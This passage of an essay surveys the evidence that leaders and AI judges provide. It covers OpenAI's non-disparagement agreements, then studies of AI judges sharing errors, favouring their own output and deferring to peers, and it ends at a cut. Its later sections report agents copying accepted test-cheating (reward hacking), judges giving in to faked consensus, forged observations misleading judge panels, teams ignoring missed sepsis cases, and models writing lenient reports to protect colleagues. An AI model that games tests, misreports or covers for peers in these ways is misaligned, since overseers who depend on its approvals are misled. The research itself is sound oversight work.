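Non-disparagement agreements, which are promises not to criticise a company, can limit what former employees say about its chief executive. Former employees no longer depend on the chief executive, so they ought otherwise to be better witnesses than current staff. In May 2024 Vox published leaked documents showing how OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign such agreements. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Altman said he had not known about the threat to people's shares and was embarrassed by it, and OpenAI dropped the policy.

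Anthropic had put similar promises into some severance agreements and stopped enforcing them after the criticism of OpenAI. One of its founders said the wording of some agreements had been unclear. Critics dispute this, citing former employees who remember explicit bans on criticism.

Suppose 10% of the people who leave a trustworthy leader would criticise the leader publicly, and 40% of those who leave an untrustworthy one would. If a non-disparagement agreement silences 90% of these critics, only 1% of the first group and 4% of the second would still speak out. The table compares what an outsider can learn in each case, along with two other kinds of evidence. All the numbers are invented.

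| Evidence | Probability if leader is trustworthy | Probability if not | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current employee with valuable shares praises the leader | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 |
| Leaver who is free to speak does not criticise | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.5 |
| Leaver who signed the agreement does not criticise | 0.99 | 0.96 | 1.03 |
| Leaver risks losing money in order to criticise | 0.01 | 0.04 | 1/4 |
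| Staff openly oppose a decision and the leader gives way | 0.20 | 0.10 | 2 |

Because of the agreement, silence is almost no evidence, but criticism from the few who speak anyway still counts. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign even though he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. (He kept them after OpenAI changed its policy.) His refusal is good evidence that he was sincere. But he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as AI approached human abilities, which is different from having caught Altman in a lie.

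Outsiders also need to know how many people could have spoken. Suppose 100 people leave a company and each decides independently whether to give up money to criticise its leader. The chance that at least one does so is 63% if the leader is trustworthy and 98% if not. An outsider who thinks there is a 50% chance that the leader is trustworthy should lower that estimate to 39% after hearing only that such a critic exists. If the outsider had picked one of the 100 in advance and that person turned out to be a critic, the estimate should fall to 20%.

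Open dissent by current staff is harder to interpret. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had promised $50 million to Leading the Future, a political fund that campaigns against candidates who favour stricter regulation of AI. *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that Brockman withdrew his support after intense backlash. *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) draws on internal messages and gives OpenAI's staff much of the credit for his withdrawal.

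Untrustworthy leaders probably give their staff more to object to, but their staff may be more afraid to object. If both effects are strong, dissent alone is weak evidence about a leader. The table is based on the assumption that a trustworthy leader is more likely to hear objections and act on them, although a calculating one might also give way once opposition became damaging. The episode is better evidence about OpenAI's staff, because if they will oppose their president where their managers can read it, fear is less likely to explain their praise on other occasions. But a political donation is easy to see, and employees may be much less able to object to things that leaders do in private.

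Staff will also notice what happens to colleagues who cause trouble. A week after the report about Brockman, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) described a dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of three people who had helped investigate a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The three published a letter answering allegations about why they were fired, and OpenAI responded with an internal memo and a public statement. OpenAI may have had good reasons, but if the remaining staff believe it punished these people for what they found, they will be slower to speak up, and their silence will be weaker evidence that nothing is wrong.

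### Rules instead of references

Some people conclude that outsiders should stop trying to judge these leaders' characters and insist on rules that would restrain them whatever they are like. Altman made a similar argument at the trial, saying that he and his co-founders had started OpenAI partly because they thought no one person should control AI with human-level abilities, "no matter how good their intents are". Sutskever is more pessimistic, expecting whoever ends up in charge of such a system to be skilled at using power. He compared the choice to "choosing between different politicians".

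The likelihood ratio supports their caution. Testimony with a ratio of 9 would be far better than most of the evidence about Altman or Amodei, but it would still leave someone who started at 50% with a 10% chance of being wrong. That may be acceptable when choosing a babysitter, but not when choosing who should control a technology that could do enormous harm. A rule that lets other people stop the leader is useful when the testimony turns out to be mistaken. Outsiders can also read the rule if it is published. Critics of Anthropic complain that they can't read the company's agreement with its investors. That agreement may determine whether the directors chosen by Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's mission, could dismiss Amodei.

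OpenAI's rules in 2023 gave its directors the legal power to dismiss the chief executive, and they dismissed Sam Altman. He was reinstated five days later because the staff, Microsoft and the other investors trusted him more than they trusted the board, or at least preferred him. A rule like this works only if enough people will follow it when someone powerful objects, and that depends partly on whom they believe.

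Directors also need testimony to decide when to use their powers. OpenAI's board acted on a memo whose author had not spoken to most of the people he described. He had suggested several people for the directors to talk to, but did not know whether they ever did. If the directors had questioned those people separately, they might have found errors in the memo. Had it proved accurate, they would have had firsthand accounts to show the staff before seven hundred of them signed the letter calling for the board to resign.

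## Errors that AI models share when they check one another

An AI judge's approval of changes to a company's software can be weak evidence, because the judge may make the same mistakes as the model that wrote them. This is so even though the judge usually has no stake similar to those of the OpenAI employees who signed the letter, who had shares to sell and colleagues to protect.

In the extreme case, the company has one copy of a model approve the work of another copy. The second copy is well placed to check the work in one sense, since it has learned everything the first has. It can also catch some slips, because models usually choose their words partly at random, and one copy may drop a minus sign where the other would not. But it can't catch a mistake that both copies learned in training. If the model has learned that a certain function sorts a list in ascending order when it really sorts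 in descending order, the first copy will write the bug and the second will approve it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions. It always gets 88 right and 8 wrong, and it gets each of the other 4 right half the time, so it averages 10 wrong answers. On average, a copy of the model will agree with 9 of those 10 wrong answers (the 8 it always gets wrong and one of the other two) and with 89 of the 90 right ones. The copy's agreement therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.99/0.9, or about 1.1, which raises an engineer's confidence in an answer from 90% to only 90.8%. Agreement from the disciples of Goldman's guru, who believe whatever he says, would not raise it at all. If an equally accurate model made its errors independently, the ratio would be 0.9/0.1 = 9, and its agreement would raise the engineer's confidence to 98.8%.

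### How many errors a second model lets through

Most companies would use a different model as the judge, but it may still share some of the first model's errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, define false agreement as the case where two models both accept the same false claim. Suppose that model A accepts 10% of the false claims it meets, and that model B, which checks A's work, accepts 20%. If their errors are independent, both accept 0.1 × 0.2 = 2% of false claims. In general, if *a* and *b* are the two error rates and *r* is the correlation between the errors, the share that both accept is

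*ab* + *r* × √(*a*(1 − *a*)) × √(*b*(1 − *b*))

For A and B the square roots are 0.3 and 0.4. With a correlation of 0.25, false agreement is 0.02 + 0.25 × 0.12 = 5%, so B passes half of A's errors instead of a fifth. The last column of the table also rests on the assumption that B approves 90% of the true claims that A accepts.

| Correlation | False claims both accept | Share of A's errors that B passes | Likelihood ratio of B's approval |
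|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 20% | 4.5 |
| 0.1 | 3.2% | 32% | 2.8 |
| 0.25 | 5% | 50% | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 8% | 80% | 1.1 |
| 0.67 | 10% | 100% | 0.9 |

The table stops at 0.67 because two models can't share more errors than the more accurate one makes. This limit is the upper Fréchet bound. The lower bound is zero or *a* + *b* − 1, whichever is greater, so models that accepted 60% and 70% of false claims would both accept at least 30% of them. In the bottom row, B approves all of A's errors but only 90% of A's true claims, so B's approval is slight evidence that A is wrong.

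A more accurate model can be worse at catching another model's errors if the two tend to make the same ones. Suppose the company replaces B with model C, which accepts only 15% of false claims but whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 with A's. About 6.9% of false claims would get past both A and C, so C would accept more than two-thirds of the false claims that A accepts, compared with half for B.

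Planting faults in the code might not show how many of A's faults B misses. B may well miss only a fifth of the planted faults, because they are unrelated to A's blind spots, so the engineers would have to test B on faults that A had made.

### Mistakes in common

Language models share many errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, collected the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, and of 349 models to a second set of 12,032. When two of the 71 models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. In the larger group, the figures were 42% and 13%. Pairs from the same company agreed more often, as did pairs of more accurate models, even from different companies.

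Models can choose the same wrong answer more often than random choice would predict because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also tested whether accurate models might look alike simply because they miss only the trickiest questions. They found that models' mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions.

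Models from different companies may also be related. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two.

Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the key for marking the others. This model overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. It often overrated models from its own company the most. It underrated more accurate models, because it marked their correct answers as wrong on questions that it had got wrong.

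Goel and colleagues looked for the same effect in judges that mark written answers. Accurate models agree largely because they are right, so the researchers measured only the agreement beyond what the models' accuracy would produce:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Goel and colleagues had nine AI judges mark 39 models' answers to difficult exam questions without seeing the correct answers. All nine gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. One judge, a large model from Alibaba's Qwen family, passed 71% of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from a large Llama model, made by Meta. On a multiple-choice version of the test, the small Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

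Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable models from different developers made more similar mistakes. If this continues, AI judges will be least independent once models are too capable for people to check, which is when people will most need those judges. However, the models in both studies are now old, and a correlation doesn't prove that similarity causes the higher marks. To test that, researchers would have to make a model less similar to its judge without making it less capable, and Goel and colleagues say nobody yet has a good way to do so.

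### Reading internal states instead of answers

Two models might reach the same wrong answer through different internal processes. If so, a company could make its checks more independent by examining what happens inside the models instead of what they write. Gorbett and colleagues tested this on 15 models from five families, using five collections of true and false claims. For each model they trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts whether a claim is true from the numbers inside the model as it processes the claim.

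Models' stated answers tend towards "yes", so the researchers first adjusted them to accept as many claims as the probes did. Two models' answers then both accepted 13.3% of false claims on average, while two probes both accepted 9.1%. By the formula, the error rates alone would produce an overlap of 9.3% for the answers and 5.4% for the probes. Correlation added a similar amount to each, 4.0 percentage points for the answers and 3.7 for the probes. The correlation itself was also about the same, at 0.25 for the answers and 0.28 for the probes, so the probes shared fewer errors because they made fewer. The probes also had an advantage because the researchers trained them on claims marked true or false, while the models answered without such training.

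Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to prove that models share some errors, even when the right answers are unknown, by asking about opposite claims. If two models both accept that sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two and also that it is larger, each must be wrong at least once. But if both accept only that it is larger, their answers are consistent, and their agreement looks just like agreement on the truth. The researchers prove that the verdicts alone cannot expose these consistent errors without further assumptions.

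In three of the collections, 8% to 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted were false, but contradictions could prove only 2% to 11% false. Looking for contradictions works least well on models trained to be consistent, which companies would most like to use, because these models seldom contradict themselves.

The researchers then trained a detector to pick out the false claims among those that two probes had both accepted. The detector did no better when it read both models than when it read only one, and an accurate probe trained only to tell true claims from false ones did better than the detector. This suggests that a more capable checker is the best way to find errors that two weaker ones share.

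The two models in these tests judged the same ready-made claims. Their errors may be more strongly correlated when one model checks text that the other wrote, but Gorbett and colleagues did not test this.

### Do AI judges favour their own work?

In 2023 Lianmin Zheng and colleagues listed among the biases of AI judges that they seemed to prefer their own answers. In 2024 Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng found that this preference correlated with models' ability to recognise their own summaries of news articles.

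An AI judge that prefers its own answers may be right to do so. If a model writes the better answer 80% of the time, a perfectly fair judge would choose that model's answer 80% of the time. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares the marks a judge gives its own answers with more trustworthy marks for the same answers, and counts only the difference as bias. According to *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Žatuchin, 2026), another 2025 study, by Chen, Wei and colleagues, used tasks with checkable answers and found that strong judges' preference for their own answers was mostly justified.

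A model that prefers its own wrong answers may not be favouring itself. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that a model that got a question wrong is probably a poor judge of anybody's answer to it. They took questions that a judge had got wrong and replaced its answer with another model's wrong answer, to see whether the judge would choose that one too. On one exam, a large Llama model chose its own wrong answers over better ones 65% of the time, only 23 percentage points more often than it chose other models' wrong answers. A small Llama model chose other models' wrong answers more often than its own. Across 37,448 comparisons, only about a tenth of the apparent self-preference remained after they accounted for how often judges chose other models' wrong answers, and it was mostly in larger models.

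A result from the same year seems to point the other way. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked AI judges whether code would pass particular tests, then ran the tests. When code failed a test, OpenAI's GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to say it had passed if the code was its own rather than an unrelated model's. These false passes were rare, since GPT-5 judged about 97% of the tests correctly overall. Several other judges showed little or no self-preference.

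Pombal and colleagues call this bias, but shared error could produce the same figure. A model that misunderstands a problem when writing code may misunderstand it in the same way when judging that code, and so conclude that the code works. Another model's faulty code probably reflects a different misunderstanding, which GPT-5 can notice more easily. If so, GPT-5 was like a model approving the work of an identical copy, and would have made the same mistakes without any preference for its own work.

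Hiding the author's name from the judge should help if judges favour particular authors, but not if they share the authors' errors or tastes. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which used medical answers, judges preferred their own answers without knowing who had written them. Telling them who the author was reduced the preference by about 8%. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had judges rate selections that models had made instead of text they had written, so there was no familiar style to respond to. Self-preference then disappeared. But labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another's lowered it, whoever had made it. So a company should still hide the names, though this will not remove a preference for familiar writing.

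That preference may extend to AI writing in general. Žatuchin reanalysed an experiment in which five models chose between two descriptions of the same product, film or research paper, one written by a person and one by a model. All five chose the product descriptions written by OpenAI's GPT-4 between 77% and 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. The models showed no detectable extra preference for their own descriptions. All the models date from 2024 or earlier. Žatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, but the calculations use public data, so anyone can check them.

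On a panel of AI judges, a bias that all of them share is a worse problem than each judge favouring its own developer's models, because the other judges can outvote one that does so. *M-GATE* (2026) used judges from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to mark translations and found that this favouritism was small. But comparing the judges with one another can reveal only the biases on which they differ. If all three prefer the phrasing typical of AI models, the comparison won't show it.

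### Do different developers make judges independent?

Companies often choose judges from several developers in the hope that their errors will differ, and this does help with favouritism. Pombal and colleagues found that a committee of judges from five families showed less self-preference than its individual members, though it still showed some. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found, according to Žatuchin, that even judges that never marked their own work rated models from their own family 3.4 to 8.4 points higher.

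Shared errors are harder to get rid of. In tests by Gorbett and colleagues, the average correlation between two probes' errors was 0.36 when the models came from the same family and 0.26 when they came from different families. False agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, because about half of it came from the models' error rates, not correlation. With a different type of probe, false agreement was slightly higher across families than within them. The rate varied far more between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%, so a company would learn more by testing the pair of models it plans to use than by checking who made them.

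Larger panels have the same weakness. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine judges from seven model families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. By the formula for the effective number of endorsers, nine such judges count as about 2.2 independent ones. All nine gave the same answer on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of them. If their errors had been independent, a unanimous answer would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. Removing Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the better-known judges, made the panel slightly more accurate.

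In each of the three most similar pairs in Kohli's panel, the two models came from different developers. The most similar pair, at 0.60, was a Claude model and a Gemini model. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the effective number fell to 1.9, because the best judges tended to fail on the same items. None of the judges saw another's verdict, so they could not have influenced one another.

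Some of these errors may be reasonable readings that the judges shared but most people did not. Many of the sentences were ambiguous, and Kohli counted as correct whatever most of 100 people had said. Ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, because the nine judges counted as only two independent ones on another test with fixed answers. Ten people, measured against the majority of the 100, counted as four to six independent ones. People therefore seem to differ from one another more than the models do, although the comparison slightly favours them because they came from the group whose majority decided the correct answers.

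Changing how the judges work has not helped much either. When Kohli asked them to reason step by step before answering, the average correlation rose to 0.46. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tried using decision models as judges, which only give a probability for each permitted answer. This makes them much cheaper and faster than ordinary AI judges, which write out an explanation with their verdict.

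Rao and Callison-Burch took 84 of the errors that one decision model, Jev, made most confidently, and checked how three ordinary judges from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek had marked the same items. Of the judges' 252 verdicts, 96% repeated Jev's error. To estimate the rate expected if the errors were independent, the researchers counted how often each judge gave that wrong answer on other items with the same criterion and the same correct answer, and found a rate of 50%. For a second decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the corresponding figures were 87% and 48%.

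This limits what a company can gain by letting a decision model settle the cases it is confident about and sending the rest to an ordinary judge. The combination usually saved money, but it was at most 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge, even when the researchers chose the most favourable cut-off in hindsight.

Rao and Callison-Burch can't say why such different judges make the same errors. The judges may have learned similar things from similar data, and the Decider's developers used another OpenAI model to label some of its training examples. All of the judges may apply the criteria too literally, or without conventions that the human raters followed. The raters may also be partly responsible. Of Jev's 84 confident errors, 72 were on items that several people had rated, and those people had disagreed with one another on 62 of them.

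Variety among models can still help. When Goel and colleagues trained strong models on weaker models' answers, the strong models improved more if the weaker ones had been making different mistakes from theirs. Kohli calculates that halving the correlation between the nine judges would raise their effective number from 2.2 to 3.5. But so far neither a different developer nor a different design has reliably produced judges with different errors.

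A check that uses different evidence may do better. Pombal and colleagues could count GPT-5's false passes only because they ran the code, which can expose a fault even when the judge shares the misunderstanding that caused it. The tests may be wrong, especially if the model that wrote the code also wrote them. Even so, a software company that already has two AI judges would probably catch more faults by running each change against tests its engineers wrote than by adding a third judge.

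## How AI agents respond to a peer's opinion, conduct and interests

Two AI judges can make the same mistake without any contact. Agents that work in a team also read one another's answers, see which work passed, and sometimes learn that a bad report would harm a colleague. Any of this information can change a judge's verdict, and therefore how much a company can rely on that judge's approval.

### What a model could gain

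Training can give an AI model an incentive to vouch for another model. In reinforcement learning, a developer scores a model's attempts at a task and adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. If a developer rewarded both a coding agent and the model that judges its work whenever a change reached customers, both would learn to get changes released. Agents can have a similar incentive within a single task if they are told in their instructions that they will pass or fail together. A model that earned high scores in training by agreeing with users may also go on agreeing with other agents, even though it no longer gains anything by it.

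In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run, which included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader favored one thing and its users or developers favored another. Versions from later in the run were more likely to do what the grader favored.

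Developers grade AI judges too. A judge that scored well by predicting which faults would turn up later would have learned something like a stake in being right, while one that scored well by agreeing with other judges would have learned to predict those judges. The o3 experiment shows that training can produce a preference for the grader, but not how strong that preference is in the judges companies use.

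### What peers think

In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) asked four small models questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. Each model wrote a short answer, then answered again, either after reading the views of six named people the researchers had invented or without seeing any views. A separate classifier estimated the probability that the second answer supported a particular wrong claim. This probability averaged 32.6% when all six people made that claim, 14.2% when the model saw no views, and 9.0% when all six gave the correct answer.

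Wrong peers worsened models' answers more than right peers improved them, although a figure of 14.2% could not fall far. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) avoids that problem by separating models that started out right from those that started out wrong, and reports the same imbalance. Labelling a peer as an authority also made models more likely to choose its answer, right or wrong.

Shehata and Li (2026) tested three more capable models in *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*. Each model had to find an identifier by linking three facts scattered through a computer log, and every prompt suggested a wrong identifier. Some prompts added that two or more AI auditors had unanimously agreed on the wrong one, but the auditors did not exist. On problems involving software fault reports, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 100% without the auditors to 23% with two. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy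 was at least 59% on every set of problems, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never adopted the auditors' answer.

Telling a model only that one auditor would check its work made almost no difference in eight of the nine combinations of model and problem set, so the models that gave in were mostly responding to the claimed agreement. Their response to it was not very sensible, since in one case reversing the order of two auditors in the prompt raised accuracy from 37% to 61%.

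Shehata and Li conclude that GPT-5.4 often worked out the right answer and then gave a false one to please its peers. Their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence that it gave in to them. They judged the model's private work by counting how many of the three facts its written reasoning cited, but on one set of problems GPT-5.4 cited almost none of them even when it got every answer right.

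In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) examined models' internal representations using two-step questions, such as where the author of a certain novel was born, which requires identifying the author first. Models that had given in to a unanimous majority still represented the intermediate step behind their original answer. A group's stated consensus can therefore overstate how far its agents agree. One small model gave in on 8% of questions when its earlier answer was visible to it and on 89% when the researchers hid that answer.

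Deference to peers may also have less to do with pleasing anyone than it seems. *Not Just RLHF* (2026) reports that peer pressure worked mainly by suppressing internal activity that normally accompanies reasoning. Restoring that activity made the wrong answer about 16 percentage points less likely, while undoing the increases that pressure caused in other activity had almost no effect.

An agent that ignored its peers would be no better, because it would never learn from their corrections. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, point out that a model may change its answer because its answers are unstable anyway, because of the position its peers take, or because their reasoning persuades it. A company wants its agents to change their answers only for the last reason. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*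 (2026) compares ways of making models resist wrong peers. On subjects where the models could reliably work out the answers, asking them to reason first was the only method that made them better at both resisting wrong peers and accepting right ones.

### Whether it matters who the peer is

Shu (2026), in *Forged Peer Judgments Mislead Multimodal LLM Judge Panels*, tested whether models give an opinion more or less weight depending on whose it is, as one would expect if they deferred out of respect for their peers. Seven judges from different developers had to choose the better of two answers to a question about an image. Before deciding, each judge read a quoted observation about the point on which the answers differed. Shu sometimes presented the judge's own earlier observation as its own and sometimes as another judge's. The quotation overturned nearly the same share of correct verdicts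 under both labels, and the difference of 0.17 percentage points could easily be chance.

Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, found that peers' group labels affect how often models adopt their answers. Twelve models saw seven peers give the same wrong answer. The models switched to that answer 13.3% of the time when the peers had no label, 16.7% when the peers belonged to the model's own group, and 7.6% when they belonged to another. The effect appeared even when the groups were just "blue" and "green", but mostly disappeared when the models reasoned step by step.

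The two results are compatible. Shu's judges received a specific observation that they could evaluate, while the models in the other experiment received little more than an answer and a label. Shu also compared a judge with its peers, rather than one kind of peer with another.

A judge that pays so little attention to the source is easy to fool. In the larger of Shu's two datasets, false observations written by another model to mislead the judges overturned 35% of correct verdicts, while judges' genuine mistakes overturned 24%. The forgeries were also more concise and confident, which may explain some of the difference. To guard against forgeries, Shu collected every judge's observation before showing any judge a quotation, and discarded quotations that contradicted most of the other judges. This blocked 85% of the forgeries but also discarded about 5% of real judges' correct observations.

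### How several judges become one

Suppose three judges each approve 90% of sound changes to a program and 20% of faulty ones (invented numbers), and their errors are independent. The table shows how the value of three approvals changes if the second and third judges see the first one's verdict and sometimes copy it.

| How often the later judges copy the first | Likelihood ratio of three approvals | An engineer's 50% becomes |
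|---|---|---|
| Never | 91 | 99% |
| Half the time | 11 | 92% |
| Nine times in ten | 5.2 | 84% |
| Always | 4.5 | 82% |

Judges that always copy add nothing to the first judge, but copying even half the time causes most of that loss, cutting the ratio from 91 to 11.

A panel can perform worse than a single judge if all its members read the same misleading message. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, had six open models decide whether texts were harmful, first alone and then after reading a message in which six invented peers all gave the wrong answer. All six models changed their verdict from safe to unsafe on one harmless question about the best way to gut a fish.

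When the models judged alone, their majority vote wrongly flagged 22% of the harmless items. After the misleading message, the average model flagged 87.5% of these items and the majority vote flagged all of them. Condorcet's theorem works in reverse when most judges are usually wrong, so a majority vote is wrong more often than the average judge. The majority vote still wrongly flagged 43% when peers abstained, so part of the effect came from asking again in the presence of others.

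When peers urged a verdict, the models adopted "unsafe" about 75% of the time but "safe" only 17% of the time. These figures don't show how easily peers could persuade a software company's judges to approve bad work, which is the company's bigger worry.

Having a separate judge read the whole discussion may not solve the problem, because the peers' views can change the judge's ratings. Guerra and colleagues had AI judges rate identical answers with and without those views. One judge gave higher ratings when the peers were right and lower ones when they were wrong, but four others, including two from OpenAI, did the reverse. The researchers compare this with clinical trials, where the people assessing patients often don't know who received the treatment. They suggest that a judge could rate the answer first, then read the discussion and report whether it changed the rating.

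### What peers do

Agents also respond to their colleagues' conduct. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test that every correct program failed. The instructions forbade tricks to get past the test and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent could still cheat by writing a program that gave the answer that test required. The OpenAI model that Vaid used in most of the 17 experiments did this 7% of the time when working alone.

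Agents working in teams could read their teammates' programs in a shared record, which marked each program as accepted or rejected. When the record contained a cheating program that had been accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it also cheated, compared with 4% of agents that saw only honest work.

The word "accepted" was a mistaken endorsement, since an automatic check had approved a program that broke the rules. Withdrawing that endorsement reduced cheating but did not stop it. In one experiment, 96% of agents copied an accepted cheat, and 68% still copied it when the record added that an audit had reversed the decision. In another, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw the results cheated. A recommendation from the cheater had no apparent effect. When the cheater praised its own method in the team's chat, 53 of 84 agents cheated, compared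 with 54 of 84 when it kept quiet.

Even without any loyalty to a teammate, agents could be influenced by an accepted cheat because it suggests that cheating is allowed or because it shows them how to do it. Vaid found evidence for both. When agents had no example to copy, 30 of 68 cheated when told that programs passing the visible tests would be accepted, compared with 4 of 68 when not told this. Many agents also copied cheats marked as rejected, which showed how to cheat without suggesting that it was allowed.

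Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, while the others cheated 2% of the time. None of the 3,055 agents cheated on the networks' second problem. In a separate experiment, however, agents that had seen a cheat that was accepted were more than twice as likely as others to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation.

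Honest agents could slow the spread of cheating by warning the team early. When the record carried no verdicts, a warning in the team's chat reduced the number of cheats from 54 to 18 out of 84. Once the record had marked the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite the warning. Vaid therefore recommends that a system accept work only after it passes hidden tests, and that warnings reach the team before work is accepted.

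Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these experiments, and it reported the faulty test all 84 times that it saw an accepted cheat. The models may rank differently elsewhere. Vaid cites a 2026 study by Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A company that tests an agent only in isolation may honestly vouch for it without knowing much about how it will behave in a team.

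### When safety is nobody's task

A team can also do worse than its members even when none of them breaks a rule. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked Claude models to write a program that would decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The two goals were to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both, so the agents had to choose.

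The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model they tested, the team's programs caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's programs did. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and 5 points or less with two less capable models. On another task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of any model, so a good result on one task does not guarantee a good result on another.

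Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which people or agents fail to act because the job seems to belong to someone else. Each programmer was assigned only one part of the program. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program and discover that it missed patients. When they did discover this, they more often ignored it, explained it away or left it to others. Some of the doctors who failed to report an impaired colleague similarly said they had thought somebody else was dealing with it. The agents' behaviour may be a side effect of good training, since developers usually want an agent to keep to its assigned task.

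Peer review did not reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers' instructions told them to consider the safety of the whole program. Telling every programmer to take personal responsibility for safety did not work reliably either, and a group chat helped only some models. The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work and to put one agent in charge of the finished program's safety, with the power to change any file.

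The narrow scope of each review could explain why peer review failed. Eight reviewers can each be right that one part does what its author intended, even though nobody has vouched for what the parts do together. The safety lead can run the whole program before approving it, and that approval covers the question that matters to patients. However, all the teams used Claude models, and another Claude model classified the agents' behaviour, so the classifier may have missed failures it would have made itself.

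### When a bad report would harm a colleague

Potter and colleagues (2026) found that models may assess a fellow model too favourably when a bad report would harm it. A replication supports the direction of this effect but not its exact size. It also found that models were about as lenient towards human colleagues.

The comparison with humans counts against a special loyalty among AI systems, but the models might still have a general tendency to protect a good colleague, human or AI. They might also be playing a role learned from human writing, in which sympathetic characters often stand by a friend who is about to lose a job. Or the leniency may depend on particular words, in which case describing the same consequences more drily would reduce it.

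These explanations predict different behavior. A stable loyalty should persist when the wording and setting change, while role-play should weaken as the situation becomes less like a story. The published results don't show which explanation is right, and more than one could be.

The judge's approval has become weaker evidence, whatever the cause. Suppose a judge normally approves 90% of sound work and 20% of faulty work, but approves 40% of faulty work when told that a rejection would harm the agent. The likelihood ratio of its approval falls from 4.5 to 2.25. The simplest precaution is not to tell the judge what will happen to the agent, and to have someone else decide that later.

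### What developers tell their models

Anthropic released a constitution for Claude in January 2026 that covers how the model should treat other agents. Claude should treat the agents it works with, including copies of itself, much like colleagues, with courtesy and reasonable good faith, but should not join them in anything harmful or deceptive. When asked to evaluate other models, including its own copies and successors, it should do so without special leniency. If another agent passes on an approval it lacks the authority to give, Claude should treat it only as a report that somebody approved.

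OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, leads to a similar result through more general rules. Instructions that a model finds in files, quotations or tool outputs have no authority by default, so the model should treat a peer's message that arrives this way as information, not an order. OpenAI also forbids its models to adopt goals of their own, such as self-preservation. Shielding another model from a bad report would presumably break the same rule.

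Rules about authority help less with deference, because a peer can mislead a model without giving it orders. The six people who were wrong about cracking knuckles, for example, only offered an opinion. Written rules also don't guarantee good conduct. Agents in Vaid's experiments cheated even though the instructions to every agent forbade it. Claude models resisted their peers in two of the experiments described here, in line with Anthropic's rules, but teams of Claude models also built the programs that missed many cases of sepsis.

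A company can check its own judge with fairly little effort. It can submit the same faulty changes in two separate sessions, once on their own and once with a note that another agent has already approved them, and count how many more the judge lets through with the note.

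## Critics, rivals and AI debate

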